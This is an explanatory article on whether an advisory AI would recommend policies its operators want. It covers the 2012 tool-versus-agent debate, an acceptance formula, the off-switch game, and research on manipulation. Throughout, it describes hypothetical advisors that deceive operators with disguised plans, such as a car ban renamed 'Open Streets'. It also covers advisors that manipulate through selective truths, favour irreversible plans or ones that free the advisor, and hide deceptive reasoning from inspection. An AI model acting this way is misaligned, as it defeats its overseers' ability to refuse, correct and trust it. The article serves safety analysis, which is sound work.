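# Can an advisory AI be trusted to recommend policies its operators want to implement?

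## What is an advisory AI, and how did this question arise?

An advisory AI is an AI system whose only intended output is a recommendation, which people can accept or refuse. It cannot move money, operate machinery or give orders. Writers on AI safety have considered such systems as a way to benefit from a very capable AI without giving it the power to act. Whether this is safe depends on what the system would recommend, and one argument holds that people's right to refuse largely determines that. A plan that nobody carries out achieves nothing, so a system that chooses its advice by results should propose plans that people are willing to carry out. The argument came up in an online debate in 2012, along with the main objection to it, which is that a clever enough advisor might deceive people into accepting its plans.

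The system is the *advisor*, and the people who receive its recommendation and decide whether to act on it are its *operators*. A *policy* is any plan or rule that the operators could carry out, such as a route to the airport, or the rule "take the motorway unless it snows". A *utility maximiser* is a system that chooses the output with the highest expected value on a fixed scale of outcomes. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a route planner ranks outcomes by minutes on the road, with fewer being better. The motorway always takes 40 minutes. A short cut takes 30 minutes four times in five, but 90 when the level crossing is closed. The short cut therefore averages 42 minutes, so the planner recommends the motorway.

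An *operator model* is the advisor's prediction of how its operators will respond to each possible message. A route planner would have one if it had learned that a certain driver refuses every toll road, or always takes the first route listed. It could then estimate how long this driver would spend on the road after seeing each screen it might display. Much of the dispute over advisory AI concerns what happens when a system moves from estimating the results of each option, such as how long a route takes, to estimating the results of each message.

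The question has become practical because people now ask AI systems what to do about their money, health and work, and get fluent, personalized recommendations. Many have no independent way to check the advice.

### Tools, agents and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set off the 2012 debate with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Karnofsky declined to recommend it. One of his three main objections was that the institute assumed any highly intelligent machine would be an *agent*, a system that acts in the world to maximise something, and ignored the possibility of a *tool*.

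Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another, or ignore the program. Karnofsky granted that one can fit a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every outcome) to any behaviour, including the program's. But he argued that no single quantity drives the program, so nothing would lead it to trick the user.

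Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as each following two instructions. The first, which they share, is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The agent's second instruction is to execute A. The tool's is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well on P. The tool is never instructed to increase P in the world. He concluded that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but that there was no reason to expect deliberate deception in what it displayed. People could inspect its reasoning, and could test a proposed goal on a tool before giving that goal to an agent.

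This depends on whether programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky thought they could in nearly all existing software. He also thought, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

An *oracle*, in this literature, is a system that only answers questions. Its output resembles a tool's, and many people use the two words interchangeably, but Karnofsky insisted on a difference. He had seen oracles described in two ways. In one, the oracle is an agent with dangerous goals, and its makers have shut it in a box and hope to coerce answers from it. In the other, its makers have given it a carefully designed utility function, under which it "wishes" to answer helpfully. In both cases the oracle selects answers that serve a goal, as an agent does, whereas Karnofsky's tool has no goal.

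In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised worries about oracles that show why their goals matter. According to the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he worried, among other things, that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy and useless questions, or simplify or control the world to make questions about it easier to answer. Either behavior would make sense only for a system that gains from answering questions well in general, not just the one it has been asked.

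The institute had already answered the suggestion that an AI could simply answer questions and so do without goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its researchers, had argued that such a system needs goals to decide how to think, since it must plan what to learn and pick out good answers from an enormous space of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague. He pointed out, in effect, that a program can search hard for the best route and still only show it.

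### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle", meaning an oracle that answers with plans. He objected that it sounds safe only while it is stated in English. To "describe the consequences to the user", a program needs a rule for choosing among the possible descriptions. He thought a designer would arrive at roughly this rule: model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. A program with such a rule contains an operator model and chooses its words for their effect on the operators.

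Yudkowsky also went through some code that Karnofsky had sketched in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. The code turned the user's request into a scale of value, predicted the outcome of every possible action, and reported the action that scored highest. Yudkowsky first pointed out that no planner can run through all possible actions. Even route finders use shortcuts, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a path within a known factor of the best. Anybody can count the moves in a given solution of a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. On open-ended problems, an advisor will at best return a good plan. Which good plan it returns will depend on what its search method finds easily as well as on the scale of value, so operators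 cannot infer the plan even if they know exactly what they asked for.

The advisor's report may also be hard for its operators to understand or verify. If somebody asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn must move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an advisor recommends a DNA sequence, saying it will yield a protein that cures cancer, its operators may have no way to verify for themselves that the protein will fold as promised.

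Designers might respond by adding intelligibility or accuracy to what the system maximises. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show what could follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is none, that he will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. He kills himself. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was true. A system scored on good outcomes instead of accurate statements could do well by telling the patient a falsehood that led him to do something it counted as good. If it were scored on his happiness, it would tend to persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky wanted to show that "just make suggestions" leaves most of the design unspecified. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

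The example only works if the system predicts how the patient will react and takes the consequences into account. A program that ranked treatments from a fixed table of prices and cure rates would never arrive at the lethal answer. So the two men's disagreement is about whether a very capable advisor could work like that program, and they argued about this in the comments under the reply.

Karnofsky suggested a program built on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It would compute a policy, then use fixed procedures, not driven by any utility function, to print the policy and answer questions about its effects. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI was the wrong basis, because its equations concern only the system's own sensory inputs and cannot express a goal about the outside world. More generally, he doubted whether a planner with superhuman and alien methods could tell people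 what to do without reasoning about which statements they would understand or misunderstand. He allowed that a planner whose thoughts humans could read directly was "not unthinkable", but expected it to be hard to build.

He argues that even a plain list of effects involves a choice. Suppose two plans would both get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. Every plan has a huge number of effects, so a usable report must omit nearly all of them. To keep the right ones, such as the loss of the music collection, the system must know what the people it advises care about.

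Karnofsky answered that ordinary software has dealt with this difficulty many times. He wouldn't understand the internal calculations of Google Maps, but the map shows him the route and lets him see why it goes that way. Yudkowsky thought the comparison too easy. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest in recommending films, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Neither man persuaded the other. Karnofsky's argument is the stronger one where a fixed display can show everything the user needs to know, as a map can for a drive across town. Yudkowsky's objection becomes stronger as policies get longer and stranger, because somebody or something then has to decide what to tell the operators.

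Yudkowsky accepted that routing plans through people might change the risk. He wrote that he had thought a lot about what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" made by an AI, but had not got far in stating it precisely.

### What a power to refuse might do

In the same debate, Stuart Armstrong, co-author of a paper on oracle AI, argued that a superintelligent tool would be driven to produce seductive plans. A commenter on his post pointed out that the same pressure could also benefit the operators. Because the operators mostly decide what happens after the advisor produces a plan, the plan's merit to the advisor depends heavily on how receptive they are to it. An advisor with aims they would dislike might therefore write misleading plans, because deception would get it better results. But attention to the operators' reaction might also make its plans more reasonable. It would not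 propose killing all humans, because the plan would be ineffective if the operators refused it, as they would.

Both effects can appear in a single case. Suppose a driver refuses toll roads and, if the planner's suggestion does not appeal, drives the usual way in 50 minutes. The toll road takes 30 minutes and the best free road takes 40. A planner that ignored the driver's reaction would display the toll road and its toll, and the driver would reject it and go the usual way. The benign effect occurs when a planner with an operator model suggests the free road instead, which the driver accepts. The planner can shorten the trip further, to 30 minutes, by displaying the toll road and leaving out the toll. A planner that accounts for the driver's response avoids the useless suggestion in either case, but whether it gives honest or dishonest advice instead depends on which messages it can send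 and what the driver can check.

In later replies, the same commenter said the problem depends on what the advisor's score measures. If the score includes how operators respond to seeing a plan, the advisor judges the act of showing the plan by its consequences, just as an agent judges its actions. If the score excludes their response, that problem may not arise, but it becomes harder to specify what makes a plan good, because the natural measure of a plan's quality is its expected consequences.

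*Acceptance* is the operators' decision to carry out a recommended policy. *Endorsement* is the approval they would give the policy if they understood what it does and leads to. The driver who sets off without knowing about the toll has accepted the route, but he would not have approved it if he had known. Operators may also reject a policy they would approve if they understood it, just as a driver may reject a detour because it looks long on the map, though he would gladly take it if he knew about the accident on the main road.

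Operators either accept a plan or they don't, and an operator model can predict which. Endorsement is a judgement that people would make under conditions that may never occur, so nobody can simply observe it. The commenter's advisor drops the plan to kill all humans because the operators would not accept that plan as described to them. Since rejected plans are useless, the advisor has reason to recommend whatever the operators will accept, under whatever description they receive. How far this also favours plans they would endorse depends on how good they are at refusing all others.

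## Why would a utility maximiser propose policies its operators accept?

An advisor can achieve nothing unless its operators act on what it recommends. The *acceptance argument* draws a conclusion from this about which policies a utility maximiser would put forward. It has four premises:

1. The advisor sends whichever message has the highest expected value on its own scale.
2. A message changes the world only if the operators carry out the policy it recommends.
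3. The advisor can predict how likely they are to do so.
4. At least one message recommends a policy that the operators might carry out and that the advisor values above the *default*, which is what happens if they reject the recommendation.

If all four hold, the advisor will never recommend a policy that its operators are certain to reject. Such a recommendation would only bring about the default, and another message has a higher expected value. This does not require the advisor to care about its operators or respect their wishes. A route planner that considers only travel time would avoid a road its driver refuses to take for the same reason it would avoid one with a collapsed bridge.

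In *Tools versus agents*, his contribution to the 2012 debate, Stuart Armstrong imagined that the most effective plan by the advisor's measure is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on down a list of names. An agent could start at once, but Armstrong argued that a tool couldn't usefully propose the plan, even in obscure language, because after killing Abdul and Beatrice people would begin to suspect that it was a bad plan, and stop. Acceptance therefore has to last for as long as the policy depends on it. This did not reassure Armstrong, who inferred that the advisor would favour plans that nobody could stop once they had begun, or that nobody would want to stop until it was too late.

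### The formula

Let a(m) be the probability that the operators accept the policy recommended in message m. Let V be the value of that policy to the advisor if they carry it out, and V0 the value to the advisor of the default. The advisor gets V with probability a(m) and V0 the rest of the time, so the expected value of sending m is

a(m)V + (1 − a(m))V0 = V0 + a(m)(V − V0).

If V0 is the same for every message, the advisor ranks messages by a(m)(V − V0), the chance of acceptance times the improvement over the default.

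Suppose a city council asks an advisor how to reduce traffic. If the council rejects the advice, it will do nothing, which is worth 0 to the advisor. A drastic policy, banning private cars, would be worth 100, but the council would never accept it, so proposing it has an expected value of 0. A sound policy, charging drivers to enter the centre, would be worth 40, and the council would accept it 90% of the time, so proposing it has an expected value of 36. A timid policy, retiming the traffic lights, would always be accepted but would be worth only 10. The advisor therefore proposes the charge, because it has the highest expected value.

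This proves that the advisor will not openly propose a policy its operators are sure to refuse, even if it values that policy far above the others. It does not prove that V measures anything the operators care about. The 100, 40 and 10 could be the profits of a company that sells toll cameras, and the advisor would still recommend the charge. It also does not prove that the charge is the best policy for the city. Residents might be better off with the traffic lights, for instance if the charge fell mainly on night workers who have no other way to travel.

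Businesses already adjust advice to how likely people are to accept it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a study of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells warehouse workers which size of box to use. The researchers changed the recommendation when workers were more than 50% likely to overrule it. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. In this case, both the company and its workers could see what a good recommendation was, and the company could measure whether the new ones saved time.

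Even an advisor that shares most of its operators' values may not recommend the better of two policies. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an expert who knows the value of two projects and a manager who can accept the expert's recommendation or keep an outside option. Each project is worth as much to the expert as to the manager, but the expert gains nothing from the outside option. The expert therefore compares the projects by their probability of acceptance times their value, as in the formula with V0 = 0.

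In their example, the first project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the second 4 or 6. If the expert always recommended the better one, the manager would know that the first was worth 7 when recommended, but that the second was worth 4 or 6, or 5 on average. A manager whose outside option is worth 5.25 would accept the first and refuse the second. The expert can make the second more credible by recommending it less often when it is worth only 4. In the resulting equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither person gains by changing alone), the manager always accepts the first project but accepts the second only a quarter of the time. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, either recommendation has the same expected value to the expert, since 1 × 1 = ¼ × 4. The expert then recommends the first project 40% of the time, although the second is worth four times as much to both of them.

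### What the argument assumes

The council example depends on six assumptions. Some determine what the advisor recommends, and others determine whether the operators benefit from being able to refuse.

- *The message affects the world only through the operators' decision.* Reading the recommendation must not itself change anything that the advisor values.
- *The operator model is accurate.* The advisor must know the real chance that the operators will accept each policy.
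- *Rejection leads to a harmless default.* The operators must be able to live with what follows a refusal, and the advisor must have nothing to gain from one.
- *The policy described is the policy carried out.* Operators who accept a disguised policy have not used their power to refuse the real one, and operators who carry out half a policy may get something that nobody recommended.
- *The operators' judgement tracks what they want.* They must tend to accept policies they would endorse and to refuse the rest.
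- *The exchange happens once.* If the advisor expects to be asked again, it may also choose its advice for the trust or dependence this creates.

Several of these can fail even if the advisor cannot act for itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* says that systems that can only answer questions are strictly safer than general AIs, but warns that people would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or might come to depend on the system.

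### How good the operators' judgement has to be

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known model in AI safety that shows how much depends on the operators' judgement. In the model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot is built to maximise her utility, but it does not know U for certain.

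Suppose first that her answer is independent of U, and that she lets the robot go ahead with probability p. Waiting is then worth pU + (1 − p) × 0, which is the acceptance formula with a default of 0. The robot can usually do better by ignoring her, acting if it expects U to be positive and switching itself off if it expects U to be negative. An advisor cannot act without its operators, so it can get only the lower value.

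A robot can do better by proposing an action than by acting at once if its operator approves exactly those actions that benefit her. Say the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 50 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. Proposing the action is worth 5 if she decides by tossing a coin, but 30 if she approves it only when it is good for her. Her power to refuse then improves the outcome by the robot's own measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with such an operator never loses by waiting for her decision, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

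To cover this case, the formula's V must be the policy's average value when the operators accept it, which is 50 here, instead of its average over all cases, which is 10. Multiplying 50 by the 60% chance of acceptance then gives the right answer, 30. If the advisor's scale is unrelated to the operators' interests, their approval is not evidence of the policy's value on that scale, so the two averages are the same and the operators' power to refuse is only an obstacle to the advisor.

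Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that people can judge badly. They remark that it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They also model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 10, she permits an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth −10 about 27% of the time. As β grows, both figures approach 50%. A robot that is sure of U has reason to wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several other models of limited rationality, and proves that under them the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

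An advisor has no off switch to disable, but it chooses how to word its advice. If the advisor is certain that a policy is right and expects the operators to refuse it by mistake, it will score a message that gets around the refusal higher than one that leaves the decision to them.

Field data suggest that real operators fall between the toddler and the perfect judge. In an experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from and the merchants had information it lacked.

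### When the advisor gains from a refusal

The value of the default can reverse the advisor's choice. The table gives the scores of the three traffic policies for three different defaults.

| Policy | Chance of acceptance | Value if carried out | Score if default is worth 0 | Score if default is worth 60 | Score if default is worth −500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private cars | 0% | 100 | 0 | 60 | −500 |
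| Charge drivers | 90% | 40 | 36 | 42 | −14 |
| Retime the lights | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A default might be worth 60 if the council will build an underground line unless it adopts another policy. The advisor values the line above anything the council would accept in its place, so it does best by recommending the ban, which the council will refuse. The acceptance argument fails here because its fourth premise is false. The advisor would do equally well by saying nothing. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models this option by letting the machine withhold advice until it matters most.

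The default might be worth −500 if a main bridge were about to close and traffic would seize up unless the council agreed on a plan. The 10% risk of refusal would then count so heavily against the charge that the advisor would recommend retiming the lights instead. The council would also find it harder to turn down any proposal, so its power to refuse would protect it less.

The default may also depend on which policy the operators have just refused. Suppose the proposal to ban cars alarms the council into compromising on a very high charge, which the advisor values at 50. If the council refuses either of the other policies, it still does nothing. Recommending the ban now scores 50, against 36 for the ordinary charge, so the advisor openly proposes a policy it knows the council will reject.

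The advisor may gain from the message itself, whatever the council decides. If news of a proposed ban led enough residents to sell their cars, with an effect worth 40 to the advisor, the ban would again score higher than the charge. In the example of the patient who kills himself after reading his prognosis, the system also gets its result without anybody carrying out a policy. A reader commenting on *Tools versus agents* suggested that printing plans that nobody will carry out may pose extra dangers compared with only considering them.

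When operators ask for a list of options, the advisor can also influence their choice by how it describes each one. Armstrong's post points out that an AI is free to give random descriptions of plans it knows its operators won't carry out. It might also describe the alternatives unfairly to make its preferred plan more appealing. If this raised the council's chance of accepting the charge from 90% to 95%, the score would rise from 36 to 38.

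### When operators carry out only part of a policy

The formula treats acceptance as all or nothing, but people often follow some of the advice and fall back on their usual practice for the rest. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet represent this with an adherence level θ, the probability that a person follows the recommendation at any given step. Otherwise, the person does what they would have done without it.

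One example could describe a hospital that introduces a new treatment. With one choice of numbers, current practice is worth 0.50, and the new treatment is worth 0.55 if doctors follow the advice throughout. But the treatment has two steps, and a doctor who starts it and then reverts to habit at the second does harm, because the habit does not suit patients on the new treatment. If doctors follow each step nine times in ten, the result is worth about 0.46, which is worse than if they had received no advice. The recommendation beats current practice only if they follow more than 95% of the steps.

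Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this loss has no upper limit. For any level of partial adherence, there are problems in which advice designed for perfect followers leaves people arbitrarily worse off than current practice. An advisor that models its operators can avoid such losses by recommending policies that still work when people carry them out imperfectly. A veto does not by itself protect the operators, because the damage comes from a policy they accepted and then only partly followed.

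### When the operator model is wrong

An advisor could learn its operator model by watching what people do. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) describes an algorithm that estimates how often a person follows its recommendations and adjusts its advice as it learns. A record of past responses is most useful for predicting responses to similar recommendations. If a council has accepted every proposal about traffic lights, the advisor has learned little about how the council would react to a ban on cars.

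Suppose the advisor wrongly estimates that the council has a 50% chance of accepting the ban. It scores the ban at 50 and recommends it. The council refuses, and the result is worth 0 instead of the 36 that the charge would have brought on average. Any estimate above 36% leads to the same mistake. The advisor can also underestimate the chance that the council will accept a policy. If it puts the chance for the charge at 20%, the charge scores only 8, so it recommends retiming the lights. The council gets a policy worth 10 when it would probably have accepted one worth 40.

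If the advisor overestimates what the council will accept, the council will notice, because it will receive an outrageous proposal. But if the advisor underestimates it, the council will receive a sensible recommendation about traffic lights and may never learn that the advisor considered a charge.

Overestimates become more likely to affect the advice as the advisor compares more messages, because a search for the highest score also tends to find messages whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose the advisor considers a thousand ways of wording the ban, none of which would persuade the council. It correctly estimates that 999 of them have almost no chance, but mistakenly gives the last one a 40% chance. That wording scores 40, so the advisor sends it.

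Even with an accurate model of its operators, an advisor might propose almost any policy if it valued that policy highly enough. The ban scored 0 because the council would never accept it, but operators are seldom so predictable, especially when a policy is new to them. If a policy were worth 4,000 to the advisor and had a 1% chance of being accepted and carried out, it would score 40, and the advisor would prefer it to the charge.

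## How could operators accept a policy they do not want?

The council in the traffic example can refuse to ban private cars because the advisor openly proposes the ban. Operators can refuse a policy they do not want only if they recognise it as one, and most of Stuart Armstrong's objections in *Tools versus agents* concern differences between a plan and what the operators think it is. He assumed a superintelligent tool with no objectives except those its users give it, so none of the problems he foresaw require the tool to be malicious.

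### Long lists and menus

Suppose people ask a tool to prevent human suffering. Armstrong expected it to produce a long list of plans, and the ones people want might not be on it. The list might begin with ways to kill everyone, by plague, nuclear weapons or nanobots, then ways to lobotomise everyone, then plans that kill some people, lobotomise others and cure the rest. On the optimistic view, the list is much shorter. It contains two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease, and people choose the second.

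This is the least worrying of Armstrong's objections, and he thought such a list would be worth having. It would show the operators that the advisor had misunderstood them. They could correct it and ask again, and after a few rounds a good plan might come near the top. But an advisor produces this list only if it ranks plans by what they would achieve once carried out. An advisor that also predicts the operators' reaction would leave out the plagues, so the operators would not be warned that it had misunderstood them.

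Operators might still ask for a menu of policies instead of a single recommendation. Eli, a contributor to an online forum, sketched such a design. A planning program generates hundreds or even millions of plans that would achieve the user's goal, and simulates how each would turn out. A model of the user then ranks the plans by how much the user will like them. Eli chose this over ranking them by how likely the user is to approve them, which would reward plans for deceiving the user. The user explores simulations of the top-ranked plans, with simple explanations and, where necessary, whole textbooks. The system also points out the consequences most likely to upset the user.

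Eli also listed the design's weak points. If the model of the user lacks an important preference, a plan that violates that preference may rank highly, and the system will not flag the problem. The planner might also find high-ranking plans by exploiting the model's blind spots. And if the AI is working against the user, the design gives it many opportunities to deceive them.

A menu helps most when its entries differ in ways that operators can see. A longer menu is not necessarily safer. Suppose that one of a hundred traffic plans is much worse than the rest but is described so that it looks best. A menu of five plans drawn at random has only a 5% chance of including it. The full list always includes it, and a council that relies on the descriptions will choose it. If the advisor picks the plans most likely to appeal to the council, even a menu of five will include the bad plan. Armstrong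 considered an extreme case in which the advisor keeps revising its list based on how people will react to it. The only list it can settle on might contain a single plan, so seductive that people feel compelled to take it.

### Relying on the advisor's summary

Armstrong expected the most efficient plan to consist of steps such as implementing an algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a politician, or simply typing a sequence of commands. The plan is unlikely to be as easy to read as "kill all humans". Operators could not tell from the steps what it would do, so they would depend on the advisor's summary. Armstrong concluded that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem.

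The designers need some criterion for a good summary. Suppose they count a summary as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how they define agreement, a plan to kill everyone, summarized as "cure all humans", could then rank first, since nobody would remain to disagree. A plan to turn the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they agree could also rank first. Armstrong thought that any criterion based on people's reactions would have this weakness.

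The designers could instead specify what a summary must report, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. They would then have to list everything that matters. If they left out human autonomy, for example, a plan could sacrifice it without the summary mentioning the loss. They would therefore need to specify the criterion for summaries as carefully as the goal of an agent that acts on its own.

Operators cannot easily train the advisor to summarize plans accurately by picking the best of several summaries of a plan, because they do not know what the plan does. They could train it on toy problems, where they can check the answers, but this would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the future of humanity. Armstrong thought spot checks were the best remaining option, though he considered them weak.

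The less the operators understand the plan itself, the more serious this problem is. A city council can pay a traffic engineer to review the drawings, and the engineer will notice that every street has a barrier across it. But if a plan rests on science the advisor invented, no engineer can check it this way.

### A ban under another name

An advisor that writes its own summaries can propose the ban on cars without calling it a ban. Suppose it names the policy "Open Streets", describes clean air, quiet evenings and children cycling to school, and puts the closure of the city to private cars in an appendix. The description is so attractive that the council has a 50% chance of accepting. As before, the default is worth 0.

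| Policy | Chance of acceptance | Value if carried out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private cars, openly described | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Ban private cars, as "Open Streets" | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Charge drivers | 90% | 40 | 36 |
| Retime the lights | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The advisor now recommends the ban, because 50 is more than the 36 it would get from the sound policy.

This example violates the assumption that the policy described is the policy carried out. The other assumptions can all hold: the message still affects the outcome only through the council's decision, the advisor predicts that decision correctly, and a refusal would do no harm. The council would even judge the ban correctly if it recognized the policy as a ban. It still has its veto, but it is voting on a policy other than the one that will be carried out. Fully rational operators would allow for the advisor's reasons for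 choosing an attractive description, but the council in this example takes the description at face value.

One reply is that a weak advisor might manage only honest plans, because deceptive ones take more capability to make. If a council wants less traffic, an honest advisor only has to find a plan that reduces it, while a deceptive advisor must find a plan that achieves some other goal and also looks like it would reduce traffic.

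This is a reason to worry less about elaborate deception by weak systems. But a plan that only has to look as if it will reduce traffic is easier to find than one that will, so a weak advisor chosen for how well it convinces people may well give attractive advice that doesn't work. Nobody knows how much more capability an advisor would need to disguise a plan that does work, and the amount also depends on the operators. A pleasant name and an appendix were enough to get the plan past this council. Researchers have begun running experiments to measure how readily an AI can persuade people.

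Operators might also catch a disguise by reading the advisor's reasoning. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that much of his case assumes an opaque system, whereas many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read. The commenter added that less powerful AIs could help people monitor the more powerful ones. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, discusses a newer version of this objection. Its page *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* says that many people in the AI industry argue that an AI would have to think at least once that deceiving its operators was useful, and that people would notice the thought. The page answers that people are currently bad at reading AIs' thoughts.

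Some language models now write out part of their reasoning in English. According to *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?*, OpenAI's model o1 once wrote that it might be best "to play dumb", but deceptive thoughts can also pass through parts of a model without appearing in its English text.

Readable reasoning would help the council a great deal if it showed the advisor trying four hundred names for the ban and keeping the one that best hid it. But the advisor could choose "Open Streets" without thinking about deception, because that name scores highest when the advisor multiplies each wording's chance of acceptance by the value of the policy. Inspectors who searched only for an intention to deceive could miss that the name hides the ban, so they would have to compare the description with the plan.

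### When a true description manipulates

Everything the advisor said about Open Streets may be true, including that the air will be cleaner and that children will cycle to school. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. A rule against false statements would therefore not prevent *manipulation*, which means influencing people's decisions by means other than informing their judgement.

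Researchers disagree on a more exact definition. Carroll and colleagues do not propose one of their own but describe four axes on which the definitions differ:

- *Incentive.* Changing people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or state of mind would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent.* The system influences people through some process of reasoning or planning about how this serves an objective, and not by accident.
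- *Covertness.* People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm.* The influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Incentive and intent do little to distinguish an honest advisor from a manipulative one if both predict their operators' decisions. The advisor gains by changing the council's beliefs about Open Streets, and it chose the description for that purpose. The same is true when it openly recommends charging drivers, because it chose that policy partly for its 90% chance of acceptance.

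Covertness separates the two cases better. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know they are being influenced and meaningfully assent to it are persuaded, while those who know but do not assent are coerced. Suppose a proposal says in its first line that the city will ban private cars, then shows photographs of a car-free square. The council knows that the advisor picked the photographs to win its vote. If the council still votes for the ban, the advisor has persuaded it, however seductive the pictures are. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which may tell people nothing new but are not clearly manipulative.

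When the ban is in an appendix, the same true sentences and photographs become covert influence, because the council does not know what they are drawing its attention away from. Councillors could ask themselves whether they would still accept the policy if they knew how the advisor had chosen its words. Researchers have a harder time measuring covertness from outside. They can ask people whether a system influenced them, but people may misunderstand how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

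Harm is harder to judge, because residents might hate the car ban or might come to love the quiet streets. A definition of manipulation that requires harm would apply to the advisor only in the first case, and people would disagree about which case they were in. Covertness matters in both cases to operators who want to keep control of their decisions.

### Plans that survive second thoughts

A disguised policy, like Armstrong's plan to kill people one by one, fails if the operators see what it does while they can still stop it. A policy avoids this problem if it works well, keeps its harm hidden, or starts with an irreversible step. The advisor gets the same score in all three cases, as long as the policy goes ahead.

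Operators can give themselves more chances to notice that they do not want a policy by adopting it in reversible stages and deciding at each stage whether to continue. Suppose the council will adopt Open Streets only after a three-month trial. During the trial, drivers find that they cannot enter the city, and there is a 90% chance that the council cancels the scheme. If the advisor gains nothing unless the policy becomes permanent, its score falls from 50 to 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, so it does better by recommending the charge.

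The protection is weaker if the advisor gains from the trial itself. Suppose many residents sell their cars in the first three months, and the council can't reverse most of the policy's effects by cancelling it, so even a cancelled trial is worth 80 to the advisor. Open Streets then scores 0.5 × (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100) = 41 and beats the charge again.

An advisor can also favour policies whose harm appears only after the last point at which operators can stop them. A three-month trial will reveal barriers across the streets, but not that shops in the centre will close after two years. Some policies, like the two-step hospital treatment, do damage when people abandon them halfway. So operators need stages at which they can safely stop, and enough time at each to see the policy's effects.

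### Plans that lead back to the advisor

At every stopping point, the operators may need the advisor to explain what has happened and what to do next. Armstrong expected operators to depend on the advisor in this way even in plans without formal stages. A plan can use any resource the operators have, and the advisor may be the most powerful one. He therefore thought that plans such as building an AI with particular motivations, or freeing the advisor from its restrictions, would rank highly for almost any goal. Since the operators might refuse to free the advisor, a plan that succeeded in freeing it would have to do so subtly.

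Even if the designers prevented this, Armstrong expected the advisor to rank a plan higher if it brought people back for further instructions, because the plan would work better under the advisor's supervision. The advisor would not need to want power or attention to do this.

Going back for more advice can be sensible, as when a patient with a complicated illness sees the same doctor regularly. The council could notice and reject a clause that put the advisor in charge of the traffic lights. It would be less likely to object to a system of charges so complex that only the advisor could adjust it. Armstrong judged a superintelligent tool safer than an agent free to act, "but not by much".

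### Dangers that nobody asks about

Operators can also accept a policy they do not want when the advisor has no interest in their decision and hides nothing. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But people can easily turn the generator into a bomb, so anyone can now build a thermonuclear weapon at home. The model would have told him about this risk if he had asked, but it never occurred to him to ask.

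In this case the policy carried out matches its description, and the model did not try to influence the user's decision. But the user accepted a plan he would have rejected if he had understood where it led, so the assumption that operators' judgement reflects what they want failed.

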